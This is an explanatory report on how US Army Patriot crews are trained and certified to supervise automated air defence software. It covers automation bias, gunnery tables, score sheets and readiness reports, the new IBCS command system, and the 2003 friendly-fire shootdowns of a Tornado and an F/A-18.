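# Training and certifying crews to supervise automated air defence systems

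## What the crew of an automated air defence system does

An automated air defence system links a radar, computers and missile launchers so that the computers can find objects in the sky, label them, rank them by the danger they pose and fire at them with little human help. The best documented example is Patriot, a US-made ground-based system that the US Army and many other forces use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Navy's Aegis does similar work from ships. In both systems, the crew at the consoles enters settings before the battle, watches what the software does with them, and must stop it when it is about to hit the wrong thing. The crew does not aim the weapon or steer the missile. Drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Army air defence systems, Hawley (2017) concluded in *Patriot Wars* that the human part of automation is often the hardest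 to get right and that the technology may be the easiest.

### The people at the consoles

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, antenna masts and an engagement control station. A crew of three runs the air battle from this station, a truck-mounted cabin. Nobody mans the radar or the launchers during the battle, and the crew controls both from the cabin.

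The tactical control officer is in charge, and their first duty is to protect friendly aircraft in the battery's sector. The officer also keeps voice contact with headquarters and updates the computer as air plans and orders change. The tactical control assistant sits beside the officer, monitors the launchers, changes them from standby to operate, and presses the switch that starts an engagement. The third member, a communications operator, is technically not an air defender. This soldier handles reports, keeps the log and, in a good crew, reminds the other two of things they have missed.

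The officer and the assistant are often junior. For *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) watched crews train. They saw only lieutenants in the officer's seat, although warrant officers, the Army's technical experts, may also hold the post. The assistant is normally a sergeant or staff sergeant, but the assistants they saw were specialists, a rank below sergeant, and in one case a private.

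One level up, at the battalion, a tactical director coordinates several batteries. The Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes the director and an assistant working at two consoles, with a panel between them that shows the status of every battery. The battalion centre has no radar of its own. It combines the batteries' reports, resolves disagreements between them about a track's identity, and can order a particular battery to fire. Permission to fire may have to come from a higher level. As Hawley described the rules in 2017, the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot.

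### One track, from detection to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives the fullest public account of what happens between detection and firing. It dates from when aircraft were Patriot's main targets, and the Army has upgraded the system several times since, so the manual is a guide to the logic of the design but not to current settings.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. This difference appears late in the sequence, and most of what leads up to a shot is the same in both modes.

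The software directs the radar's search by itself. The crew can narrow the search sector, though the Army advised against this because it may delay or prevent detection. Once the radar follows an object steadily, the object becomes a track. The battery reports the track to the battalion, whose computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries.

The software next labels the track by type and identity. It uses radar measurements to classify the object as an aircraft or some kind of missile. To assign an identity, the 1987 design used a points system. A track gained points for friendly behaviour, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor or answering an electronic identification challenge, and lost points for hostile behaviour, such as entering a prohibited volume of airspace or jamming the radar. The software recalculated the total every few seconds and assigned an identity, from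 friend through unknown to hostile. There were separate sets of points for peacetime, increased alert and war, so the same flight path could get a different identity depending on which set the crew had loaded.

The crew could also identify tracks by hand, and a label entered by hand normally overrode the computed one. The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it considered the software faster and more consistent than people, and using it freed the operators to monitor the results and attend to special cases. The identification setting is separate from the engagement mode, so a crew in semi-automatic mode, with full authority over every shot, may still be acting on a label that no person has examined.

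The software then checks whether the rules in force permit an engagement. Under "weapons free", it could automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks; under "weapons tight", only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it could not engage any track automatically, but an operator could still engage a hostile one by hand. The crew or a higher headquarters sets these statuses for the whole sector or for particular volumes within it.

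Tracks that pass go through a threat assessment, which turns on a subtraction:

time left to launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If an aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 45 seconds to reach the aircraft, the crew has 15 seconds to fire. The software queues targets using this figure, the priority of the threatened place and the interceptor's flight time, and it reorders the queue every second. In the 1987 design, however, the list on the operator's screen stayed in its old order until the assistant pressed a switch again, and only a blinking track number showed that the list was out of date.

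In semi-automatic mode, the queue is advisory, and the system does not fire unless the assistant presses the switch. The display shows when a shot first has a good chance of success and when it will be too late, and the assistant must press the switch between those times. In automatic mode, the same display counts down to a launch that the computer will carry out unless an operator stops it. The crew could set a review period of 0 to 30 seconds, during which a target had to stay visible in the queue before the system fired. To stop the launch, an operator had to order a hold on the target, change its identity or change the weapons status.

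Before launch, the software challenges the target electronically one last time. A valid reply in the encrypted military mode cancels the engagement and relabels the track a true friend, while a valid reply in one of the older, open modes puts the engagement on hold. If the identification equipment is out of order, the software skips this check, so the crew has to know when a fault on the ground has left friendly aircraft without this protection.

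The operator can still abort a missile in flight, as Hawley notes. In the 1987 design, one way to do this was to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroyed every missile in the air but also made the battery lose all its tracks. If the operator does not abort the missile, the software assesses the result. If it detects no kill within a set time, it evaluates the target for engagement again.

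### Fast missiles and crowded skies

The mode a crew should use depends on the threat. Against ballistic missiles, crews have little choice but to use automatic mode. Hawley, though not enthusiastic about automation, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to conduct step by step, and that semi-automatic mode does not give enough support. A large salvo could also overwhelm a crew that insists on approving each shot. Graves and colleagues point out that the faster an object approaches, the less information a crew can gather and weigh before it must decide.

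Crews usually have more time to assess aircraft, but the sky at those heights also holds friendly fighters, tankers and patrols, and the evidence about any one of them may be incomplete or contradictory. Patriot's automatic mode suited this setting poorly from the start. According to Hawley, its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and the tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace. He calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

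Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service in 1984, units had instructions not to use automatic mode. Three years later, the U.S. Army manual named it the preferred mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The policy may have changed in between, but neither source explains the difference. Hawley complains that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which a person can influence an engagement under way. The manual lists many controls, but most are settings for whole areas or classes of target. Once a particular track is counting down, the operator can do little except stop it.

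Searching for ballistic missiles also leaves a battery less time to identify aircraft. In its planning doctrine, the U.S. Army (1997) distinguished defences designed mainly against missiles from those designed mainly against aircraft, and cautioned that the radar acquires aircraft at shorter range while it is searching for ballistic missiles. The worst case is an aircraft that the software has labelled a missile, because the crew has the least time to object when a target is classed as a missile.

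### Supervisory control and what it demands

Researchers call this way of working supervisory control, in which the machine runs the task and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. For example, a tactical control officer might let the software identify forty tracks and correct the one it wrongly marks hostile. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) found little research on how to train supervisory control for air defence, so they wrote a definition for that purpose. By their definition, an operator must understand how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's roles fit together; adjust the settings to the mission; read the displays correctly; respond appropriately; and adapt to new conditions.

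Vigilance is the ability to keep watching a display for a long time while little happens on it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked how to produce it in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators in a theatre of operations typically worked shifts of 12 to 24 hours. Soldiers seldom monitor for that long anywhere else, which makes vigilance hard to train at home.

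Situation awareness, in the standard definition by the psychologist Mica Endsley, means perceiving what is in the environment, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An officer has it if they see a fast track approaching, know that friendly strike aircraft are due back on that line and expect this one to turn for its base. Situation awareness also covers the state of the system itself. An operator who has forgotten which mode the system is in, or has not noticed that a fault is degrading the radar picture, may read the screen carefully and still misjudge what is in the air.

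Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. For example, a crew might fire at a track because the screen labels it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, without checking whether its height and speed fit the label. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, and automation bias came second from last. Many of the soldiers said that training had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply defer to the machine on a decision to fire. The warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, were more worried. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and people are poor judges of their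 own biases. Still, the interviews suggest that automation bias can come from poor understanding as well as carelessness, because an operator who does not know how the software reached a label has no basis for checking it.

### Rare errors and little practice

These demands create a training problem. The Army keeps an operator at the console largely to catch the software's errors, which are rare. An operator can work shift after shift in which every label is correct, or at least with no sign that one was wrong. Hawley argues that long stretches of good performance make operators complacent, and that people who only monitor a process are slower to notice when it goes wrong and slower to take control. Over time, they also lose skills they no longer use.

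Exercises don't automatically give crews much practice at making decisions either. Graves and colleagues observed crews fighting three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and far busier than ordinary duty. Situations that called for a real decision, beyond putting tasks in order, came up once or twice a day, and the rest of the work was procedure. Simulators can present more of these situations, but Hawley doubts that routine sessions prepare anyone for the extreme ones, where skilled intervention matters.

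Errors that are rare per hour on duty can still be common per engagement. Patriot units fought eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them brought down friendly aircraft. An operator may wait months for an engagement and then face a substantial chance of error.

Teaching crews to hold their fire whenever they are in doubt would not solve the problem. Graves and colleagues judge that letting a missile with a weapon of mass destruction reach a city or a concentration of troops would be far worse than killing a friendly aircrew. Hawley counts too little trust in the automation as a failure, as well as too much. Operators have to question the system's label when it is wrong and accept it when it is right, often within seconds, and they may never have seen a wrong one before. Hawley judges that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

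## How Patriot crews are trained and certified

The US Army trains Patriot crews in two stages. The Air Defense Artillery School at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, teaches individual soldiers the equipment and the outline of the air battle. The battalion they join then forms them into crews, which it drills and tests. Unit training follows twelve numbered steps called gunnery tables, each a group of tasks that a soldier or crew must master before moving on. The simulated air battles in the tables are rated for difficulty from 1 to 17, on a scale called the reticle aim level.

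### What the schools teach

Most of the publicly available numbers on the schools come from Graves and colleagues, who interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the school and 30 more in units between 2014 and 2016. The Army may have changed course lengths since then.

Enlisted console operators, whose job code is 14E, train for 20 weeks after basic training. Fort Sill's *Enlisted Information* describes their work as firing and engagements, while 14T soldiers look after the missiles and launchers. The 14E course is broader. Students learn to set up the equipment, report its status, maintain the communications and target-identification systems, and identify targets, along with some basic tactics. They start using the screens and controls of the engagement control station only in the later phases, partly on real hardware and partly in simulation. Most graduates then go to other jobs in the battery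 or battalion rather than straight to a console.

The basic course for lieutenants was the shortest of the three, at 18 weeks and three days. The first six weeks and three days covered leadership, planning and general soldiering. The remaining twelve weeks covered short-range air defence as well as Patriot, and the Patriot training covered both the platoon leader's job and the tactical control officer's. Graves and colleagues list eight topics in the introduction to the tactical control officer's job, of which only one is engagement decisions and the assignment of weapons. The other seven concern switches, start-up, radar mapping, reports, faults, readiness drills and reorienting the system. The school kept this part short because most new lieutenants go to units that do not have Patriot, but a lieutenant in charge of a Patriot cabin has spent only a fraction of the basic course on the system.

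Warrant officers have the longest preparation. The Army picks them from sergeants, normally staff sergeants or above, who stand out for their knowledge of the system and have at least two years of leadership experience. It prefers candidates who have already spent two years as a tactical control assistant or in a comparable post. Their basic course lasted 35 weeks and covered tactics, maintenance and logistics. Students spent six or seven of those weeks on tactics, following Gunnery Tables I to IV. To graduate, they had to score at least 80% on every examination and in a simulated air battle at level 5. Warrant officers therefore arrive at their first unit with the basic gunnery certificate.

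Two further courses are for people who already know the system. The Patriot Master Gunner course, which Graves and colleagues describe as ten weeks long, admits soldiers ranked from staff sergeant to master sergeant, and 72% of students graduated. It is meant to prepare them to run training. According to RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner*, students learn to develop, carry out and evaluate a gunnery programme that takes a unit from Table I to Table XII.

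The other course, Patriot Top Gun, is for experienced officers: selected first lieutenants, captains, some majors, and warrant officers above the entry grade. Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* attributes the need for the course to experience in the 2003 Iraq war and feedback from commanders. According to the Fires Center of Excellence's *Patriot Top Gun Individual Student Assessment Plan* (2022), the course lasts six weeks, with 216 academic hours, and students must score at least 90% on every examination. Students who fail a written test get remedial teaching and one more attempt.

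The Top Gun tests cover material directly relevant to supervising the software. One written paper covers the software's limitations, the electronic identification of friendly aircraft, and the logic by which the system classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile. A student who masters this material knows why a label might be wrong, which operators ranked as the most important thing to know. Of the 1,000 points, 600 come from three closed-book papers of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and 400 come from a plan for a missile defence that the student presents to a panel of experts and senior officers, but none come from fighting a simulated air battle. Top Gun trains planners and advisers, and a crew benefits only if a graduate passes the knowledge on.

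### The gunnery tables in one battalion

The clearest public example of a unit programme is that of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment (5-7 ADA), which was based in Germany in 2008. Hawley and Mares (2007) reproduced its task list in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* and considered it an excellent structure to build on. The programme has four blocks.

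| Block | Tables | Candidate | Air battle to pass | Deadline after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | I–IV | Individual soldier | Level 5, low intensity | 90 days |
| Intermediate | V–VIII | Crew | Level 11, medium intensity | 180 days |
| Advanced | IX–XII | Crew | Level 16, high intensity | 270 days |
| Sustainment | None | Crews that have passed Table XII | None specified | Continues throughout the assignment |

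In Table I, a soldier practises setting up the control station and the radar, starting the system, recognising faults, packing everything for a move, and doing routine checks on each major item. In Table II, the soldier learns what every switch, indicator and page of settings on the console does, what the symbols on the screen mean, and how to bring the station to readiness. Table III introduces the air battle. The soldier studies the unit's standing procedures, the battery's capabilities and the basics of arranging a defence, fights simulated battles at levels 1 to 4, and learns the "fix or fight" criteria for deciding whether to repair a fault at once or carry on with it.

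Table IV is the first certificate. It includes the level 5 battle, truck maintenance and a licence to drive the crew's vehicle. Only two of the 34 tasks in the four basic tables consist of fighting an air battle. Much of the rest is necessary, since a crew must be able to start the radar before it can manage a battle. Still, a soldier can spend most of the first 90 days on the equipment and comparatively little time on deciding how to use it.

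From Table V onwards the crew trains and passes together. Table V has battles at levels 6 to 9 and adds planning work, in which the crew designs a defence for the scenario and enters the orders that reserve parts of the airspace for friendly aircraft. In Table VI, the whole battery packs up, reconnoitres a new position and sets up there, all in daytime. Table VII is a rehearsal that combines Tables V and VI. Table VIII is the test, and it has seven collective tasks: planning reconnaissance, packing up, setting up again, fighting aircraft, fighting ballistic missiles, reloading launchers and running a command post. Soldiers do these tasks under varying conditions of simulated nuclear, biological or chemical attack, which can mean working in protective suits.

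Tables IX to XII repeat the pattern at a higher level. The battles in Table IX run from level 12 to level 15, the move in Table X takes place at night, and Table XI is again the rehearsal. Table XII has the same seven tasks as Table VIII, but crews perform them in darkness and under a busier, more complicated sky.

Published descriptions of the levels give little detail. Biggs (2008), in *Missile Defense Certification*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reports that the intermediate battles, levels 6 to 11, lasted 45 to 60 minutes and had minimum numbers of attacking aircraft and missiles, as well as equipment failures for the crew to deal with. Crews preparing for Table VIII used a level 10 battle in which several units shared their tracks over the network. By this description, a higher level gives the crew more to do. The scenario's writer determines whether it also brings more ambiguity,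 such as a friendly aircraft that looks like a missile.

A sample form in the 5-7 ADA papers, filled in with illustrative entries, shows how the sequence might run for one person. Sergeant Jones arrives on 4 April 1994 and passes Table IV after 67 days, Table VIII after 159 and Table XII after 203, well within all three deadlines. The lieutenant and the communications operator in the same crew arrive at different times but share Jones's dates for Tables VIII and XII, because the three take those tests as a crew. The form's date suggests that the Army had the twelve-step structure in place long before the 2003 war.

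The last block, sustainment, is the least defined. For as long as they stay in the unit, soldiers read manuals, attend tactical seminars in the battery and battalion, and occasionally refresh old skills. Hawley and Mares wanted rigorous training to continue during this block, partly because they doubted that 270 days is enough to make a competent operator.

They also disagreed with the usual reading of the certificates. They called a crew with Table VIII a "novice" crew, able to handle normal problems but likely to struggle with difficult or ambiguous ones. They told commanders not to confuse being certified, by which they meant having passed the required test, with being qualified, which meant being able to do the job in hard and unfamiliar conditions. Official usage can put qualification first. Biggs quotes a 2004 directive from US Strategic Command, which coordinates missile defence globally,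 under which a person qualifies by showing proficiency in some skill, and certification later approves a crew for operations.

It is also unclear whether new soldiers meet the Table IV standard when they reach their units. Unit personnel often told Hawley and Mares that soldiers came out of the 14E course already certified at Table IV. The people who trained them in the units generally thought they did not meet that standard, and interviewees made the same complaint about lieutenants. Hawley and Mares declined to settle the dispute and advised units to repeat the basic block with everyone, especially if more than a month had passed since school.

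### What an evaluator scores

The 5-7 ADA programme requires a "Go" on every task that applies to a soldier's position in the crew. A Go means the soldier did the task to the published standard. There is no higher grade, so a barely adequate performance and an excellent one look the same on the record. Where a task is scored in points, a Go requires a minimum score that varies with the test. The Top Gun course sets it at 90%.

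Biggs reproduces two score sheets for the crew tests that show how the Army applied its standard in 2008. The first covers the 47 steps of setting up the control station. The crew starts with 100 points and needs 70 to pass. An evaluator deducts 3 points for each step done wrongly and 6 for each step left out. The evaluator deducts 31 points, enough to fail the crew, for ignoring a safety instruction marked "danger" or for exceeding the time limit.

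The air battle sheet works the same way with 200 points, of which the crew must keep 140. The small deductions are again 3 and 6 points. The large ones are these:

- 30 points for each failure to activate or deactivate an airspace measure within 30 seconds of the ordered time
- 30 points for each error in certain important pages of settings
- 30 points for each hostile aircraft or missile that gets through to a defended place because of a crew error
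- 61 points for each friendly aircraft that the crew engages by its own error

A crew can lose 60 points and still pass, but shooting down one friendly aircraft fails it even if it does everything else perfectly. An otherwise perfect crew that lets two hostile missiles through scores exactly 140 and passes. On this sheet, the Army therefore treated shooting down one friendly aircraft as worse than letting two hostile missiles through. That ranking is defensible for a conventional air raid and matches the tactical control officer's first duty, but it fits less well when a missile may carry a weapon of mass destruction.

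The heavy penalty for settings errors also makes sense, because so much of Patriot's behaviour depends on what the crew has entered beforehand. The term "crew error" is harder to apply. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew follows procedure and fires, an evaluator could blame either the crew for not checking or the machine, and the sheet has no rule for deciding between them.

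Some test items require the crew to check the system. The officer must verify the identity of all targets, use the override switches to keep the system from engaging aircraft that are not hostile, and report unusual tracks. The evaluator also questions the crew about rules of engagement, identification criteria and how to recognise anti-radiation missiles. But these items are among more than 300 that Biggs counted across the various Patriot check sheets. An omission loses 6 points, so a crew could fail to verify identities and still pass, provided that no friendly aircraft came to harm. The scenario therefore matters more than the list of items, because a crew that never meets a mislabelled aircraft can earn a full score without showing that it would notice one.

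In 2008, the basic tests took place within the battery, and a maintenance officer from the brigade, the headquarters above the battalion, typically gave them. The brigade was responsible for the intermediate and advanced tests and usually borrowed evaluators from a sister battalion when it could. These evaluators are independent of the crew but belong to the same small community and work under the same pressure to have units ready. Hawley and Mares told commanders to protect the integrity of evaluation with "No rubber rulers!", meaning that standards should not be relaxed when somebody needs a pass.

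### Who trains the crews in a battery

The battery has most of the responsibility for basic gunnery and for battles at levels 1 to 4. According to Graves and colleagues, the Army had no official position for a battery trainer, but every battery in their interviews had appointed one as an extra duty. The trainer managed and taught the programme for new arrivals and for anyone who needed a certificate.

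Most of these trainers were senior first lieutenants or sergeants of various grades. One was only a specialist, who got the job because of turnover in the unit and his "knack for teaching". None was a warrant officer, although warrant officers have the longest schooling on the system. Some commanders took care to choose a very knowledgeable person, while other appointments depended on who was available.

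Many trainers had received little or no preparation for teaching. Any preparation they did receive often came from the battalion's standardisation officer or sergeant, who is responsible for keeping training uniform across the batteries. A few had graduated from the Master Gunner course, which exists to prepare trainers. The others relied on their own experience, existing battery or battalion materials, and lessons they wrote themselves.

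These findings come from two installations and may not hold for the whole force, but they are consistent with an older concern. Hawley and Mares argued in 2007 that instructors should be experts with recent experience of the job and should also be able to teach, since knowing a system does not make a person good at explaining it. Relying on volunteers and vacancies will sometimes produce such an instructor, but it also lets mistakes spread. A trainer who misunderstands how the software identifies aircraft will teach that misunderstanding to every new crew, and no one in the battery may know enough to correct it.

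### Certified crews and readiness reports

The Army's field manual on Patriot gunnery, FM 3-01.86, set the minimum number of crews. According to Biggs's 2008 summary, a battery needed two certified crews for the engagement control station. It also needed one crew each for the radar, the power plant, the antenna masts and the command post, plus a reconnaissance team, five launcher crews and two teams to reload missiles. The battalion headquarters needed two crews for its own control centre. A unit lost its certification if it fell below these numbers or if one of its equipment crews failed an evaluation.

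Crews also had to renew their certification. They had to repeat Table VIII every 180 days until they passed the advanced test, and complete Table XII every year. Graves and colleagues confirm the figure of two certified control station crews for 2014 to 2016, and add that both should be certified on Table VIII and Table XII. Two crews can cover a full day only if each works twelve hours. Eight-hour shifts require a third crew. In peacetime the Army treated this crew as a reserve for maintaining skills, though it was also supposed to meet the minimum standard.

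Crew certificates feed into the unit status report, which every battalion sends up the chain of command regularly and whenever its condition changes significantly. The report compares the unit's people, equipment and training with what it would need in war, and summarises the result as a rating. C1 means ready for combat with no deficiencies, C2 means ready with minor deficiencies, C3 means ready with major ones, and C4 means not ready. C5 is for units that are unready by plan. The ratings go into a central database that the Joint Chiefs of Staff use to see which forces are available.

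If a battery loses one of its two control station crews, the loss can therefore show in a report that senior commanders read. This gives a battalion a strong reason to certify crews on time, but much less reason to keep improving a crew that has already passed, because the rating would not change. Hawley and Mares accepted that status reporting might make it necessary to certify at 180 and 270 days, but they did not accept that the calendar is any guide to how long learning takes.

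The reports also leave out most of what the evaluators saw. Biggs points out that two certified units count as equally ready even when one has people with four years' experience in key posts and the other has people on their first deployment. In 2008 Patriot evaluators recorded their results on paper, and the Patriot force had no shared database for them. The Navy, by contrast, stored the individual results of its ships' missile defence tests centrally. Without such records, the Army could count its certified crews but could not easily find out which errors crews kept making. Biggs was writing about information systems and did not test whether better records produce better crews, but a training school would probably struggle to correct common mistakes if no one tracked them.

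### Table VIII under the current rules

A training circular, TC 3-01.86, which the Army revised in spring 2016, replaced the old field manual. It keeps the twelve tables, with Table VIII for intermediate certification and Table XII for advanced certification.

Under the 2016 edition, a battery taking Table VIII has 45 minutes to pack up. At the new site, it has 45 minutes to be able to fire and 60 minutes to reach the full state of readiness its commander has ordered. The clock for setting up starts when the first vehicle passes the stake marking its parking place. Both setting-up limits are the same as on the 2008 score sheet. The tables measure this part of the work most exactly, but they test it as separate drills, and the circular does not require evaluators to test the drive between the two sites. A battery following a moving army would have to find its way over unfamiliar ground, deal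 with breakdowns and still arrive on time.

*1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* (Lessmeister, 2015) describes one such test at Fort Hood, Texas, in May 2015, shortly before the revision. The battalion's soldiers had spent several weeks living and working as if deployed. They packed up, drove in convoy to a site that a reconnaissance team had already surveyed, and set up again, while the crew in the control station checked for the green lights that show each launcher is working. One battery was attempting to certify as a whole for the first time since returning from the Middle East the year before. The article, a public affairs piece, gives no details of the air battle, so it does not show how demanding that part was.

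Sergeant First Class Kevin Timmons, the battalion's master evaluator, told Lessmeister that Table VIII certification allows a Patriot unit to qualify for deployment and shows that it is ready for a real mission anywhere in the world. Hawley and Mares claimed much less for the same certificate, partly because they were considering how the crew handles confusing air traffic, while Timmons meant the whole unit, including its ability to move and reload. A battery can be ready in Timmons's sense and still have a novice crew at the consoles. In addition to the tables, the Army has an outside team known as SPEAR evaluate units again before they go overseas.

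### The new command system

The biggest change now under way is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects different types of radars and launchers so that any suitable sensor can guide any suitable weapon. According to the trade outlet Tactical Defense Media, it is the planned replacement for the command posts of Patriot, THAAD (the Army's other large missile defence system), and the brigade and higher headquarters. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) explains that the system combines data from many sensors into one picture of the air, which soldiers at every level of command see through a common interface.

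The common interface is the most obvious gain for training, because an operator who moves from a battery to a battalion, or from Patriot to another weapon, would not have to learn a new console. Intelligence Community News' *Northrop Grumman and U.S. Army Demonstrate integrated battle command system at Pentagon* claims that IBCS replaces seven older command systems and "fundamentally changes the training paradigm". That phrase is product promotion, and no course length, test or pass mark supports it.

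The gunnery tables are written for a battery with one radar and a three-person crew in its own cabin. The Watch reports that IBCS lets commanders spread equipment over wide areas in whatever combinations they need, and compute a firing solution from several sensors. A crew may then have to judge a track that the software has assembled from radars it does not control and whose faults it cannot see. Several items on the old score sheet would need rewriting. One is the set of procedures for a battery that has lost its link to headquarters, because the new network is supposed to reroute data automatically when a connection fails. The Army would also have to decide who belongs to a crew and which mixture of sensors and launchers a certificate covers.

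The Army does not appear to have published answers to these questions, and as of late 2026 IBCS seems to have no public equivalent of the gunnery tables, with stated levels, deadlines and minimum numbers of crews. The public record shows familiarisation and testing. The U.S. Army's *Center supports battle command system from lab to field* (2025) reports that in July 2025 soldiers from the commands in Europe and Korea visited an engineering centre in Alabama to learn about the system and meet the technical experts who would join their units to support it. That help matters because battery trainers who teach from experience will at first have little experience of IBCS.

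In October 2025 soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, used IBCS in a flight test at White Sands, New Mexico, the last event of an operational test. The U.S. Army reported that the soldiers tracked two manoeuvring cruise missiles, identified them as hostile and destroyed each with the first interceptor. This is good evidence that a trained crew can fight with the new system, but since both targets were hostile, it does not show whether a crew would hold fire when it should.

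In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit train on new Patriot software that the Army had written to correct faults exposed in Iraq. The unit completed its training events on schedule, but individuals and crews did not perform as well as intended. If the Army measures the move to IBCS mainly by events completed, it could miss the same problem.

The Army is also changing who maintains the equipment. In April 2026 Task & Purpose reported that the Army had created a new job, 14W, for soldiers who will troubleshoot and repair both Patriot and THAAD. The Army planned to have about 300 of them and to let new recruits enlist for the job from October. Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) described the change as a merger of the operators' job, 14E, with the launcher specialists' job, 14T. But Colonel Angela Chipman, an Army personnel officer, had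 told Task & Purpose that both jobs would stay for the foreseeable future and become slightly smaller. On her account, the 14E course remains the enlisted route to the console. Specialist repairers might free operators from some maintenance, but operators will have more time to practise air battles only if units choose to use the time that way.

In August 2025, the brigade that runs air defence training at Fort Sill split recruit training between two battalions. Previously, one battalion had done most of it. The brigade also put officer training under one of the two and warrant officer training under the other. Johnson (2025), in *30th ADA Brigade realigns training responsibilities in reorganization ceremony*, says the aim was to distribute resources better and mentions no change to the length or content of any course.

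## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and what investigators said about training

Patriot's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

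US crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, counts 11 American engagements in total, so 18% were friendly fire. In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery, but no one was killed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) includes this incident in its count of three friendly fire cases in 12 engagements, although the Patriot crew did not fire.

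The 18% is a share of shots fired, but crews had far more chances to make a mistake than the number of shots suggests. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the rate of friendly fire was quite low by that measure. With so much friendly traffic, though, even a very reliable system was likely to make a few fatal errors.

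### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

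The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment did not answer the Patriot battery's electronic challenge. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

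Both the Patriot system and equipment on the Tornado had failed. The Patriot software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

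The aircraft's IFF also had a fault. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The board ruled out the navigator having switched it off.

The crew accepted the label and fired. Scharre describes the battery as working in semi-automatic mode, so the operators could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

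It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. Hawley says less than ten seconds, while the British board says one minute. They may have measured from different points, but the difference matters for training because a crew can make several checks in a minute and hardly any in ten seconds.

Earlier decisions by other people had left this crew with few ways to check whether an aircraft was friendly. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board judged that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

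The poor connection may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Only Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working. The people who wrote the return routes for aircraft had not accounted for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. The Tornado was following the published speed and height.

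### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the war. Riggs (2004) reported on this in *Blue On Blue* for a Texas television station after travelling with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. In Kuwait, the station's team watched false ballistic missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

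The battalion wanted to learn to tell false tracks from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. Riggs also quotes an Army briefing, accidentally made public, about a battery in Jordan that had seen false tracks before the invasion. Nobody had passed that experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

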